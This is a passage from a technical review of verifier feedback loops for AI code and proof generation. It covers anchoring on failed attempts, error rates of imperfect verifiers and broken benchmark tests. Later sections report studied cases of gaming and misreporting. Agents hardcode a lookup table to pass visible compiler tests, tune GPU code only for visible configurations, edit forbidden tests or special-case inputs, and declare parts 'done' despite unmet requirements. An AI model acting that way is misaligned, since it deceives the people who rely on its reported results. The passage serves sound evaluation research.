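When the prompt includes an earlier attempt, the model tends to repeat it or change it slightly, which researchers call anchoring. In the one-step experiment, Li and Li counted exact copies of the stored failed proof, ignoring comments and spacing. When the prompt showed the model's own failed proof, Qwen copied it in 16.6 percent of responses and DeepSeek-Prover in 60.8 percent. When the prompt showed another theorem's failed proof instead, the rates fell to 0.6 and 1.6 percent. Showing the correct error along with Qwen's own failed proof reduced its copying only to 11.4 percent.

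A copy of a rejected proof can't succeed, so each one wastes an attempt. In the long Qwen loops with failed proofs and correct errors, 65.7 percent of the attempts exactly repeated an earlier proof. At that rate, 64 attempts contain only about 22 different proofs. Twenty-two fresh attempts would solve roughly half of the problems, which is close to the loop's 44.5 percent. This is a rough estimate, since loops that keep failing contribute most of the attempts, but it suggests that repetition could explain much of Qwen's deficit. Repetition can't explain all of it, because with failed proofs alone, the repeat rate was 73.9 percent, which leaves about 17 different proofs, and 16 fresh attempts would solve 46 percent of the problems, while the loop solved 23 percent. Many of the proofs that weren't exact copies were close variants. Li and Li don't claim that copying causes the lower success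 rate.

Three studies from June to August 2026 found similar behaviour in smaller models. Verma compared the text of successive programs and found that 2 to 14 percent of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt with blind resampling, against 33 to 68 percent when the model could see its failed program. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder after up to eight retries.

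| Retry condition | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Blind resampling | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Failed program and notice | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with a written diagnosis first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

Seeing the failed program lowered scores by six to seven points on the two smaller models and by about two on the largest, a difference within chance. Adding test output to the bare notice had no measurable effect. Asking the model to diagnose the failure in writing reduced the copying somewhat, but used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many output tokens as blind resampling. Verma also put solved examples from other tasks into the prompt, and they made no difference. That fits Li and Li's finding that the harm comes from the model's own attempt at the same problem.

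Verma argues that anchoring does less harm as models improve, because a better model's failed program is a better starting point. Across six configurations from two model families, the penalty in points fell as the first-answer score rose, with a correlation of 0.96. Much of that correlation is arithmetic, because a stronger model fails fewer problems at first, so fewer problems enter the loop and any harm moves the overall score less. As a share of the problems that did enter the loop, the penalty was between 14 and 18 percent for the four weakest configurations, then 11 and 7 percent for the two strongest. The correlation on that measure is about 0.6. Anchoring does seem to harm the strongest models less, but the evidence for a steady trend is weak.

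İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested three code models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on harder cases, 290 pairs of a model and a problem in which none of eight earlier samples had passed the visible tests. Each condition allowed four more attempts, and a success had to pass hidden tests as well. Blind resampling solved 26 of the 290 pairs. Showing the model its failed program together with facts from running it also solved 26. Showing the model only the failed program solved 8, and replacing the facts with generic bullet points in the same layout solved 11.

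İşcan found that the content of feedback helps and Verma found that it doesn't, but their results differ less than those conclusions suggest. Adding facts to the failed program solved another 18 of 290 cases (6 percent) in İşcan's experiment, while adding test output to it solved another 0, 6 and 3 percent of the initially failed problems at Verma's three model sizes. Neither experiment could measure effects of that size very precisely. İşcan's advantage over the placebo also reversed in a small separate sample, and the paper doesn't rule out that the form of the message matters. In both studies, feedback did no better than blind resampling overall.

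Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured anchoring before the model writes anything. The study covered six models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on program repair and on simulated tool calls, which are commands a model issues to other software. Gumaan planted a failed action in the record, such as a call with a missing argument, and compared the model's probability of writing that action before and after the failure appeared there. The change splits into two parts:

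```
change in log-probability = copying term + meaning term

copying term = log P(action | record with action and neutral reply)
             − log P(action | record before the attempt)

meaning term = log P(action | record with action and error message)
             − log P(action | record with action and neutral reply)
```

The neutral reply acknowledges the action without indicating whether it worked, so the copying term measures the effect of having the action in the record, and the meaning term measures the effect of marking it as a failure. The total effect was positive for every model, though it would be negative if error messages worked as intended. Among four candidate actions, the probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54, and the copying term accounted for 83 percent of the effect. On program repair, marking the code as a failure slightly reduced the probability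 of repeating it, but far too little to offset the copying.

Gumaan's advice seems to contradict the other studies on one point. In Gumaan's study, deleting the failed action and retrying from the original prompt caused more repetition than any other method, multiplying exact repeats by 2.6. This happened because the model always chose the most likely next token, so an identical prompt produced an identical action. Verma sampled with some randomness, as did Li and Li, so a fresh attempt could differ from the last. Blind resampling is a useful control only if the model's output varies.

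Gumaan removed 76 percent of the increase by replacing the failed action with a short description of the failure. An instruction not to repeat the action had no such effect. The closest equivalent in Li and Li's long loops is the history that includes error messages but no proofs. With this history, Qwen almost never repeated itself and did about as well as with fresh attempts. Keeping the diagnostic and dropping the attempt therefore avoids most of the harm, though neither study shows that it works better than starting again.

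### Where feedback has beaten restarting

*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where a feedback loop did better than restarts. A language model wrote a list of rules for steering an agent across a grid to three goals while avoiding a moving obstacle. The agent sometimes slips sideways when it moves, so no plan is certain to work. A model checker, a program that calculates the probability of each outcome, tested whether the rules met requirements such as avoiding the obstacle with probability at least 0.7.

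Their feedback gave much more information than a compiler error. In one example, it gave the probability of avoiding the obstacle (0.187), the position from which runs were failing, the rule that had allowed the bad move, and the risk of every available move, but it never gave the best move. In its next answer, the model added a condition to that rule to exclude risky moves.

In the restart condition, every call began from the original prompt. On randomly generated grids, Claude Haiku 5.5 with feedback wrote rules that met all requirements on 91.3 percent of the test grids, compared with 77.0 percent for restarts. The two conditions averaged almost the same number of calls, 55.8 and 56.0. The feedback condition also included some restarting, since it ran eight separate loops of up to seven rounds each and then chose among their results.

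On three families of grids with fixed layout patterns, the scores were 89.4 and 75.0 percent. That gap is just as wide, and the feedback condition used fewer calls. But results varied so much between runs that Arya and colleagues claim a significant difference only for the random grids. Both conditions scored 100 percent on one set of Mars rover scheduling problems, which left no room for a difference, and both scored zero on long Pac-Man games.

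This is good evidence that the loop as a whole can beat restarting, but weaker evidence about the content of the messages, because the feedback prompts also listed the earlier rule lists with their results and no condition used placebo feedback. The budgets also match in calls rather than tokens, and the added history makes the feedback prompts longer. Arya and colleagues contrast their result with earlier ones on tasks without randomness, where resampling did as well as feedback, but the graded scores may matter more than the randomness. A rule list with a probability of 0.79 against a threshold of 0.8 is nearly right, so a small edit is a sensible next step. A failed Lean proof gets no such score, so the model can't tell from the rejection whether the approach was close or hopeless.

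Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, reports a larger gain in Lean, where the task was to write programs and prove that they meet a specification. With the same base model, the pass rate on a pilot set rose from 46.2 percent with direct repair to 69.2 percent with a fuller scaffold. On a larger set, the scaffold solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks.

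This result doesn't conflict with Li and Li's, because both approaches it compares used verifier feedback. The scaffold also split proofs into smaller goals, looked up relevant definitions, revised proofs and stopped lines of work that weren't making progress. Such a scaffold can use many more model calls than direct repair, and the two pass rates don't show how much compute each approach used. The 23-point rise is evidence for the scaffold as a whole. Only a comparison with fresh attempts using the same amount of compute could show how much of the rise came from acting on error messages.

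None of these controlled comparisons used the strongest models of 2026. Qwen3.6-27B ran without its extended reasoning, and Claude Haiku 5.5 belongs to Anthropic's smaller and cheaper line. Li and Li mention a 2026 theorem-proving system by Requena and colleagues that used frontier models. In that system, refining a proof took fewer attempts and cost less than repeated single attempts. The system also had library search and a managed history, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback either, but it is a reason not to assume that findings from small models also hold for large ones.

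### Hints from a tutor who has the answers

Feedback is most informative when its writer already has the solution. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a model up to ten attempts at each question and compared three kinds of feedback after a wrong answer. The first was only a notice that the answer was wrong. In the second, the model being tested received the correct answer and wrote feedback on its own error. In the third, a separate model, GPT-4.1 mini, received the correct answer and wrote the feedback. For some tests, including GPQA and the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, GPT-4.1 mini also had the full worked solution. A filter masked any appearance of the final answer in the feedback, but not the intermediate steps.

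Llama-4-Maverick, an open model from Meta, reached 96.5 percent on GPQA and 73.3 percent on AIME with feedback from GPT-4.1 mini. Those scores are 10.6 and 26.7 points higher than with bare notices. The difference is larger on AIME, which has no answer options to eliminate. On GPQA, the model already reached about 86 percent with bare notices.

These gains show that models can use detailed hints, but the hints came from a verifier that had the worked solution. Such a verifier can point to the wrong step and explain how to continue from it. A high final score shows that the model can follow that guidance, which is easier than finding the solution without help.

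Even so, the models didn't make full use of the feedback. For each test, Jiang and colleagues estimated the score a model would reach if it acted on all the feedback it received. After ten attempts, the best models were still 15 to 25 percent below that score on AIME and 3 to 8 percent below it on GPQA. The models tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, a leading model in early 2025. Some of the remaining errors came from poor feedback or unclear questions, but in most cases the model failed to apply clear, accurate feedback.

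Part of the failure on GPQA comes from models repeating wrong answers. Each question has only three wrong options, so a model that gives ten wrong answers must have repeated at least one it had already been told was wrong, unless the grader couldn't read some of its answers. With bare notices, this happened on about 14 percent of the questions. Jiang and colleagues saw the same behaviour on other multiple-choice tests, where models often kept giving the same one or two options. This looks like anchoring, since the prompt contained all the earlier answers. The Llama models also ran without random variation in their output, which makes repetition more likely.

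As remedies, Jiang and colleagues tried increasing the randomness of the output with each round and rejecting answers the model had already given. Both raised the scores, but the models still fell short of the target. Overconfidence and unfamiliar subject matter didn't explain the remaining errors, and different models got stuck on different questions.

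## How verifier errors distort the result

Blind resampling with a perfect verifier can only raise a score. Real verifiers make two kinds of mistake. A false rejection fails a correct output, so the model usually has to make another attempt. A false acceptance passes a wrong output and ends the loop, so the wrong output becomes the result. Each extra attempt adds another chance of a false acceptance.

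### The arithmetic of an imperfect verifier

Three probabilities describe one attempt at a task. Here p is the chance that the attempt is correct, s is the chance that the verifier accepts a correct output, and f is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. For a loop that makes up to k fresh attempts and stops at the first acceptance:

```
acceptance rate per attempt:                a = ps + (1 − p)f
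share of accepted outputs that are correct: q = ps / a
chance of accepting anything:               1 − (1 − a)^k
chance of accepting a correct output:       q(1 − (1 − a)^k)
```

The first line calculates the chance of acceptance by adding the chance that an output is correct and passes to the chance that it is wrong and passes. The last line follows because each attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution, so the accepted output has the same chance q of being correct whichever attempt ends the loop.

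Suppose a model solves a task 20 percent of the time (p = 0.2), and the verifier accepts 95 percent of correct outputs (s = 0.95) and 5 percent of wrong ones (f = 0.05). Each attempt then has a 19 percent chance of being correct and accepted and a 4 percent chance of being wrong and accepted. The verifier therefore accepts 23 percent of attempts (a = 0.23), and 83 percent of those are correct (q = 0.83). If the loop allows up to ten attempts, the verifier accepts an output in 93 percent of loops, but only 77 percent of loops end with a correct output. An evaluator who also used the verifier as the scorer would report a success rate of 93 percent.

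The table gives the results of ten attempts with the same verifier, in percent.

| Chance that one attempt is correct | Accepted outputs that are correct | Solved, by the verifier's count | Really solved | Solved with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| 20 | 83 | 93 | 77 | 89 |
| 2 | 28 | 51 | 14 | 18 |
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The verifier is equally accurate in every row. At p = 0.02, the model writes 49 wrong outputs for every correct one, so the verifier accepts more wrong outputs than correct ones, despite accepting only 5 percent of the wrong ones and nearly all of the correct ones. The last row matters most to an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can do a task at all. The model in that row can't, yet the verifier accepts at least one of its ten outputs 40 percent of the time.

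The relationship is simpler in odds:

```
q / (1 − q) = p / (1 − p) × s / f
```

When a verifier accepts an output, the odds that the output is correct are multiplied by s/f, where s is the share of correct outputs it accepts and f is the share of incorrect outputs it accepts. Here s/f is 19. If only 2 percent of outputs are correct before verification (p = 0.02), s/f would have to be about 930 for 95 percent of accepted outputs to be correct, which requires a false acceptance rate f of roughly one in a thousand. A verifier that works well on easy tasks can therefore accept mostly incorrect outputs on tasks at the edge of a model's ability.

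The formulas still hold for a test suite, even though it returns the same result every time it runs on the same program. In this case, f is the share of the model's wrong programs that pass. The formulas stop holding when the model revises earlier attempts, because p and f can then change from one attempt to the next.

On a single task, q doesn't depend on the number of attempts, but across a whole benchmark, the share of accepted outputs that are correct falls as attempts increase. Suppose half the tasks have p = 0.2 and the model can't do the rest. With one attempt per task, 68 percent of accepted outputs are correct. With ten attempts, the share is 58 percent, and it approaches 41 percent as the attempt limit rises further. The share falls because the loop finishes most of the tasks the model can do early, so later acceptances come mainly from tasks it can't do, where every acceptance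 is a mistake.

### The ceiling in coding experiments

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured these effects on HumanEval and MBPP in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests as the scorer. For each model, they sampled at least 200 programs per problem on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

With unlimited attempts, a model's accuracy on a task rises to a ceiling of q. If a stronger model's single-attempt accuracy is above a weaker model's ceiling, the weaker model can't match it by resampling, however many attempts it gets. Some of the weaker models in the experiment had ceilings below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

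Stroebl and colleagues also read ten of the wrong programs that had passed the original tests. One was supposed to return the positive numbers from a list, but it first turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Others failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

Among programs that passed the tests, a larger share were wrong when the model was weaker. This pattern came largely from a subset of problems with poor tests. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the problems less well and so write more fragile code. That may be right, but the formula for q predicts the same pattern even if every model's wrong programs pass the tests equally often, because a weaker model writes more wrong programs.

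They then penalized false acceptances. An accepted program earned one point if it was correct and lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points if it was wrong, and a loop that accepted nothing scored zero. They calculated the average score for every limit up to 200 attempts. If the penalty is high enough, it's best to make no attempts, and at a penalty of 4 points the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families.

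The best limit on attempts is low because problems differ in difficulty. In the imaginary benchmark where half the tasks are impossible, with a penalty of 1, the average reward peaks at six attempts and is negative from 21 attempts on. Most HumanEval problems are similarly either easy or hard for a given model.

These limits on the number of attempts depend on the penalty for a wrong answer, and Stroebl and colleagues don't claim to know the right penalty for any real use. If wrong answers carry no penalty, more attempts never hurt. For the Code Llama and Command families, the share of wrong programs grew slowly with the number of attempts, so the best limit was much higher when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain why these families differed from the other models.

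Later work shows that this ceiling can change, because it depends on the verifier as well as the model and because Stroebl and colleagues' argument assumes independent attempts. Wu and Raghunathan had an 8-billion-parameter model revise its solutions to hard mathematics problems using criticism from a trained verifier. It scored 27.4 percent, compared with 17.8 percent for a model four times its size without a verifier. On the hardest problems, the scores were 5.5 and 2.7 percent. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' argument, but it shows that a weaker model with a verifier can outperform a stronger one without a verifier.

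### Correct work that fails the tests

The formulas assume that false rejections happen at random, and under that assumption they are fairly harmless. If the verifier never accepts a wrong output and s falls from 0.95 to 0.5, the loop needs about twice as many attempts to reach the same score. But a test suite can reject every correct solution that lacks some arbitrary detail. On such a task, s may be close to zero, and retrying hardly helps.

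OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents many such cases. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code but not the tests. In OpenAI's audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of these problems, or about 82, which is 16 percent of the full benchmark.

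The most common fault, in 35.5 percent of the audited problems, was a test that enforced a particular implementation. One task's tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working fix that uses a different name fails with an import error. In another 18.8 percent, the tests required behaviour that the description left out. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three bugs that the project's developers had fixed together.

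A verifier loop changes what these tasks measure. If the loop ran the hidden tests and returned the import error, the model would learn the missing name and could use it in the next attempt. The score would rise because the feedback had supplied information missing from the task description, even though the model's first fix was already correct. If the loop returned only "failed", it would push the model to change correct code.

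Models can also pass tests like these from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from the project's release history. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels that benchmark "Flawed".

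OpenAI then audited the replacement and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed that 200 of these were broken (27.4 percent of the public tasks), while a separate review by five engineers per task found 249 broken tasks (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken.

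Some of these faults cause false acceptances. The agents identified low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the main problem in 4.1 percent of the benchmark, and the engineers did so in 9.4 percent.

If every broken task were impossible, the highest possible score would be 73 percent by the first review's count of broken tasks and 66 percent by the second's. The best pass rate was 80.3 percent, so the leading model must pass many broken tasks. Low-coverage tests account for too few tasks to explain this, so models presumably sometimes guess or remember what the tests require. An evaluator therefore can't correct the score just by removing the broken tasks from the total.

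### An error table from a working agent

Few developers publish how often the verifier in their loop is wrong. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) reports this for Leni, a commercial business analysis agent made by Dastidar's company. In Leni's runs on SpreadsheetBench Verified, a set of 400 spreadsheet tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 edits the workbook and other software recalculates every formula. The verifier, a small specialised model, then compares the recalculated values with what the task asked for. Opus tries to fix any problem the verifier flags.

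The loop ran on 397 of the tasks:

| Verifier's verdict | Spreadsheet correct | Spreadsheet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 357 | 32 |
| Rejected | 0 | 8 (6 repaired) |

The verifier accepted every correct spreadsheet, so s = 1 in this sample, but it also accepted 32 of the 40 wrong ones, so f = 0.8. Of the spreadsheets it accepted, 92 percent were correct, because 90 percent were correct before any checking. A high share of correct results among accepted outputs is therefore weak evidence that the verifier is good. If the model had been right only 20 percent of the time, the same error rates would leave 24 percent of accepted spreadsheets correct.

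The six repairs added 1.5 percentage points to the score. The whole system scored 91.25 percent, 11 points above the public leaderboard's figure for Opus 4.6 with a minimal prompt. Dastidar attributes the other 9.5 points to better prompts and the rest of the scaffold. Dastidar took the baseline from the leaderboard instead of rerunning it, so that split is less certain than the count of repairs.

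Dastidar's reliability model shows how easily false rejections could cancel a gain of this size. If the model repairs a share r of the errors the verifier catches and spoils a share b of the correct outputs it wrongly rejects, one round of checking changes the success rate by:

```
(1 − p)(1 − f)r − p(1 − s)b
```

Here the first term is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.75, or 1.5 points, and the second is zero. If the verifier had rejected 2 percent of the correct spreadsheets and the model had then spoiled them, the loop would have lost 1.8 points, more than the 1.5 it gained. Better detection would help most. If the verifier had caught all 40 errors and the model had still repaired three quarters of them, the gain would have been 7.5 points.

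### "Done" before measuring

Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, found errors in their own feedback loop and grader while testing agents that design mechanical parts. Each of their 13 tasks specifies a part in words, such as a flange with a ring of bolt holes, and the agent writes code to build it. The grader compares the specification with measurements from a geometry kernel, the software that computes the solid.

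They were looking for silent failures, in which the code builds a valid solid and the agent declares it done, but at least one requirement isn't met. Four models from four companies attempted each task three times, giving 156 attempts per condition:

| Condition | "Done" claims that were correct (%) | Silent failures | Correct parts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no measurements | 64.1 | 22 | 64.1 |
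| Measurements available, original rule | 67.6 | 14 | 64.1 |
| Measurements required before "done" | 96.0 | 5 | 77.6 |
| Separate checker with measurements | 95.5 | 4 | 61.5 |

The second row contains the loophole. The original loop was supposed to show agents the measurements of their parts, but it accepted "done" even when the message included new code that the kernel hadn't measured. An audit partway through the study found this. Under the corrected rule, an agent has to see the measurements of its final code before it can finish. The measurements never include the target values or a verdict, so the agent still has to compare them with the targets itself.

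Rodrigues and colleagues credit the improvement to the corrected rule, not the feedback, because both versions offered the same measurements. But the original rule let an agent finish without seeing them. The comparison shows that measurements help when agents have to look at them, but it can't fully separate the effect of the rule from that of the feedback. The drop from 14 silent failures to 5 falls just short of statistical significance, and two of the models ran under the original rule three months later than under the corrected one. The rise in correct claims is far too large to be due to chance.

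Agents sometimes made false claims even after seeing the measurements. One agent built a bushing with a bore that stopped at 15 millimetres instead of the required 30. In its final reply, the agent noted that the bore was only half the required length but still declared the part done.

In the last condition, the same model also served as a separate checker, judging each part from its measurements. In its final verdicts, the checker passed 4 of the 7 parts that were valid but wrong and rejected 11 of the 96 correct ones. These counts exclude errors that the checker caught and the model then fixed. Most failures in this condition were code that never produced a valid solid, and the checker didn't raise the success rate above that of a single answer.

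The grader was also too lenient at first. It didn't check hole depth, so it passed a plate with holes 5 millimetres deep that should have gone through the full 8 millimetres. After tightening the checks, Rodrigues and colleagues regraded 519 stored attempts. Eighteen changed from pass to fail, and none changed from fail to pass. The old checks had missed 17 of the 48 silent failures in that set.

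An engineer on the team then judged 81 parts without seeing the grader's verdicts. With one ambiguously specified task excluded, the engineer disagreed with 4 of 62 verdicts, each time passing a part that the grader had failed. So even a grader that measures geometry exactly can make both kinds of error, because someone has to decide what it measures and how to read the specification.

### When checking is easier than producing

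Verifier loops are most useful when checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, you can quickly check a large number's two prime factors by multiplying them, but finding them from the number alone may be infeasible. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, pooled runs from the whole leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a computer's command line. For 98.9 percent of the tasks, at least one run succeeded, so a perfect verifier could have achieved a nearly full score by choosing among the existing runs.

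How much easier it is to check a solution than to find one depends on what the checker can use. Running a program on a few inputs is easier than writing it, but showing that it works on every input can be harder. When the checker has only a long argument to read, finding a flaw may take the same insight as solving the problem.

A model may gain nothing by checking its own answer. If it misread the question or doesn't know some fact, it is likely to repeat the mistake when it checks. In the formulas, f is then high for the wrong answers the model tends to give. Revision can make this worse, because the loop continues until the model produces an answer the verifier accepts. When Qwen3-8B verified its own solutions, Wu and Raghunathan saw the verifier's scores rise from round to round while accuracy stayed flat.

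Dastidar's results are similar. The loop repaired six spreadsheets with its usual verifier, but two when the model that had edited the spreadsheet also did the comparison. This was a single run. The usual verifier was also specially trained for the job, so the result doesn't show whether its independence or its training made the difference.

### Training a model to find its own errors

The trained verifier in Wu and Raghunathan's loops learned by imitating criticism that the model wrote while it could see a reference solution. This method, called self-trained verification, relies on errors being easier to find with a correct solution to compare against. A separate reward encourages correct verdicts. Training requires reference solutions, but the finished verifier works without them, so it isn't a privileged verifier.

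When the trained and untrained verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, those the trained verifier accepted were three to five times as likely to be correct. The proportion of its accepted solutions that were correct also rose as the loop continued and accepted more solutions. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, solutions accepted later were worse.

Wu and Raghunathan separated the effect of the criticism from that of the verdicts by using an answer key for the verdicts and varying only the message. On hard mathematics problems, the untrained verifier's criticism raised scores by 5.2 points over a bare notice of failure, and the trained verifier's criticism raised them by another 3.2. The content of the feedback therefore helped more clearly here than in most of the experiments with Lean errors and Python test output.

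Wu and Raghunathan also compared revision with drawing the same number of independent solutions and submitting one that the verifier accepted. Revision did better for two of the three versions of the model that wrote the solutions, and worse for the third, which was trained only to get its first answer right. The trained verifier improved both methods in every case. These experiments used small models on mathematics and science questions, and they leave open whether the method works for larger models or for code.

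### Finer scores and direct evidence

Kwok and colleagues improve the check without any training. An ordinary model judge gives each solution a whole-number score. On Terminal-Bench, this led to ties in 27 percent of comparisons, which leaves the loop no basis for choosing. Their method instead uses the probabilities that the model assigns to every possible score and takes the average:

```
score of a solution = Σ (probability of each grade × value of that grade)
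```

Suppose the judge gives each of two solutions a 60 percent chance of a 15, with the remaining 40 percent on a 16 for the first and a 10 for the second. An ordinary judge reports the most likely score, 15, for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 15.4 and 13.0. The full method also averages over repeated evaluations and several criteria.

Kwok and colleagues tested how often the verifier scored a successful run above a failed run at the same task. Guessing would give 50 percent. A finer scoring scale raised the verifier's accuracy from 73.1 to 77.5 percent, and combining three criteria raised it to 78.3 percent, which still leaves more than one pair in five wrong. Because the verifier only ranks solutions, it will choose one even if all of them are wrong.

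Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, argue that a judge that reads only the record of a run can miss what the agent delivered. In their system, one model turns the task into a list of requirements without seeing the agent's account of its work. This prevents the agent from narrowing its goal to something easier, such as passing the tests it was given. Other models then inspect files and run programs in the finished environment, and a requirement they can't check never counts as met.

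They compared the two approaches on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five recorded runs per task. The choice of run mattered only on the 36 tasks that had both successful and failed runs. With the same underlying model, Sun and colleagues' system got credit for 30 of those tasks and Kwok and colleagues' method for 24. The best published version of Kwok and colleagues' method, which uses a different model and the score probabilities, gets about 28.

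The scoring rule probably favours the new system. Sun and colleagues give credit when any top-ranked run is successful, and their system sorts runs into a few grades, so runs can tie for the top rank. A verifier that gave all five runs the same grade would get credit for all 36 tasks. Picking one of the tied runs at random would make the comparison fairer.

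## When the model satisfies the verifier without doing the task

The formulas for blind resampling assume a constant false acceptance rate, but feedback can raise the rate from one attempt to the next. When the interval function fails its third test, the message shows the model the input and the expected output. The model can then write code that returns that output for that input, whether or not the function works on other inputs. The test suite still has the same gaps, but each message shows the model more of what the suite checks.

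A model could get a faulty interval function past the tests in at least three ways. It could write a fix that passes the visible tests but misses the nested intervals, which is accidental overfitting if the model was trying to solve the task. It could add a line that handles only the failing input, which is special-casing. It could also interfere with the scoring by deleting the third test or altering the program that reports the results. Special-casing and interference are forms of gaming because the model gets its code accepted by means other than doing the task. Accidental overfitting also leads to a false acceptance, but it is an honest attempt.

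Overfitting and special-casing can be hard to tell apart. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent repairing a date library. The agent noticed that the visible tests set the default conversion factors between units of time and expected calendar arithmetic, so it wrote a condition based on that setting. This could be a sensible reading of the tests or a patch that works only in the tested configuration. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests while failing hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of gaming, and checks the code for copied test values or hardcoded answers.

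Attempts at gaming can also fail. *FrogNano* (2026) trains a small coding agent. Its grading software discards the agent's changes to the graded test files and replaces those files with the hidden tests, so an agent gains nothing by weakening them. The study therefore records whether an agent tried to game a task separately from whether the attempt could have changed its score.

### Passing only the visible checks

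*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far visible tests can overstate an agent's work. Its 30 tasks range from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agent can run the visible tests, each of which checks one feature, such as joining two tables in a database. The scorer then uses held-out tests that combine features, as the task description says real users will. The overstatement is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the held-out ones.

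Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but the gap remained and was larger on larger programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation. More search didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst gaps grew in several settings.

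In the most extreme case, OpenAI's Codex agent had to write a compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looked up the answers. This program passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. The search dropped it because the lookup table scored higher on the visible tests.

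Such exploits were rare. More often, agents wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out scores reward hacking, which is too broad, because the held-out tests are also harder. When they added combined tests to the visible suite, the average gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents had lacked feedback on whether the features worked together. On several other tasks the gap barely changed, so the agents probably lacked the ability to make them work together. On the compiler task, the gap rose by 25 points.

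*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) sorted failures of this kind by cause. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 rewrote GPU programs to make them faster. After each round, the model saw the speed and correctness of its program on a few fixed configurations, and the loop kept the new version only if the score improved. Gallego then measured the final version on a configuration the loop had never used.

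Of 53 programs that had become at least 5 percent faster on the visible configurations, 16 did not keep that gain on a new configuration. Nine used tuned code for the visible configurations and slower code for the rest. Two gave wrong results on the new configuration, and three relied on statistical features of the visible data. The other two were harmless, because the new configuration left no room for a speed-up. In one task, Opus 4.7 made its program eight times as fast as the original on the visible configurations but 10 percent slower on the new one.

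No prompt included an instruction to game the score, and the task descriptions required code that worked for any configuration. Even so, the models knowingly overfit in some cases. GPT-5.5 explained one shortcut by noting that the benchmark sizes were already known.

The same drift can occur when the verifier is a model that grades prose. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rewrite college application essays five times, with another copy of GPT-3.5 as the judge. The judge's scores rose well above those of human graders who used the same marking guide, while the human scores levelled off and then fell. A copy of the judge that saw each essay without the earlier rounds gave scores close to the humans'. The inflation was clear when writer and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when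 they saw different numbers. It was smaller with GPT-4. The models are old and there were only 23 original essays, but the result supports using a final judge that hasn't seen the earlier revisions.

### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures gaming without separating it from honest error. It takes tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, and changes the tests so that they contradict the task description. In one version a single test requires a wrong result, and in the other two tests require different results from the same input. The instructions tell the models to follow the description and to stop if the tests are flawed, so any pass violates them.

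GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests had one wrong expected result and 54 percent of those whose tests conflicted. On LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong expected result, it passed 2.9 percent. Some models edited the tests although the prompt forbade it. Others special-cased the test input or counted calls to a function so that the same input could give two different outputs. In one case, GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any text.

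The table shows how the rate changed with the design of the evaluation, in percent of impossible tasks passed. All rows use conflicting tests.

| Change | Models and tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several submissions with feedback instead of one | Average of all models, SWE-bench | 33 | 38 |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 92 | 1 |
| An option to stop and flag the task for a person | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54 | 9 |
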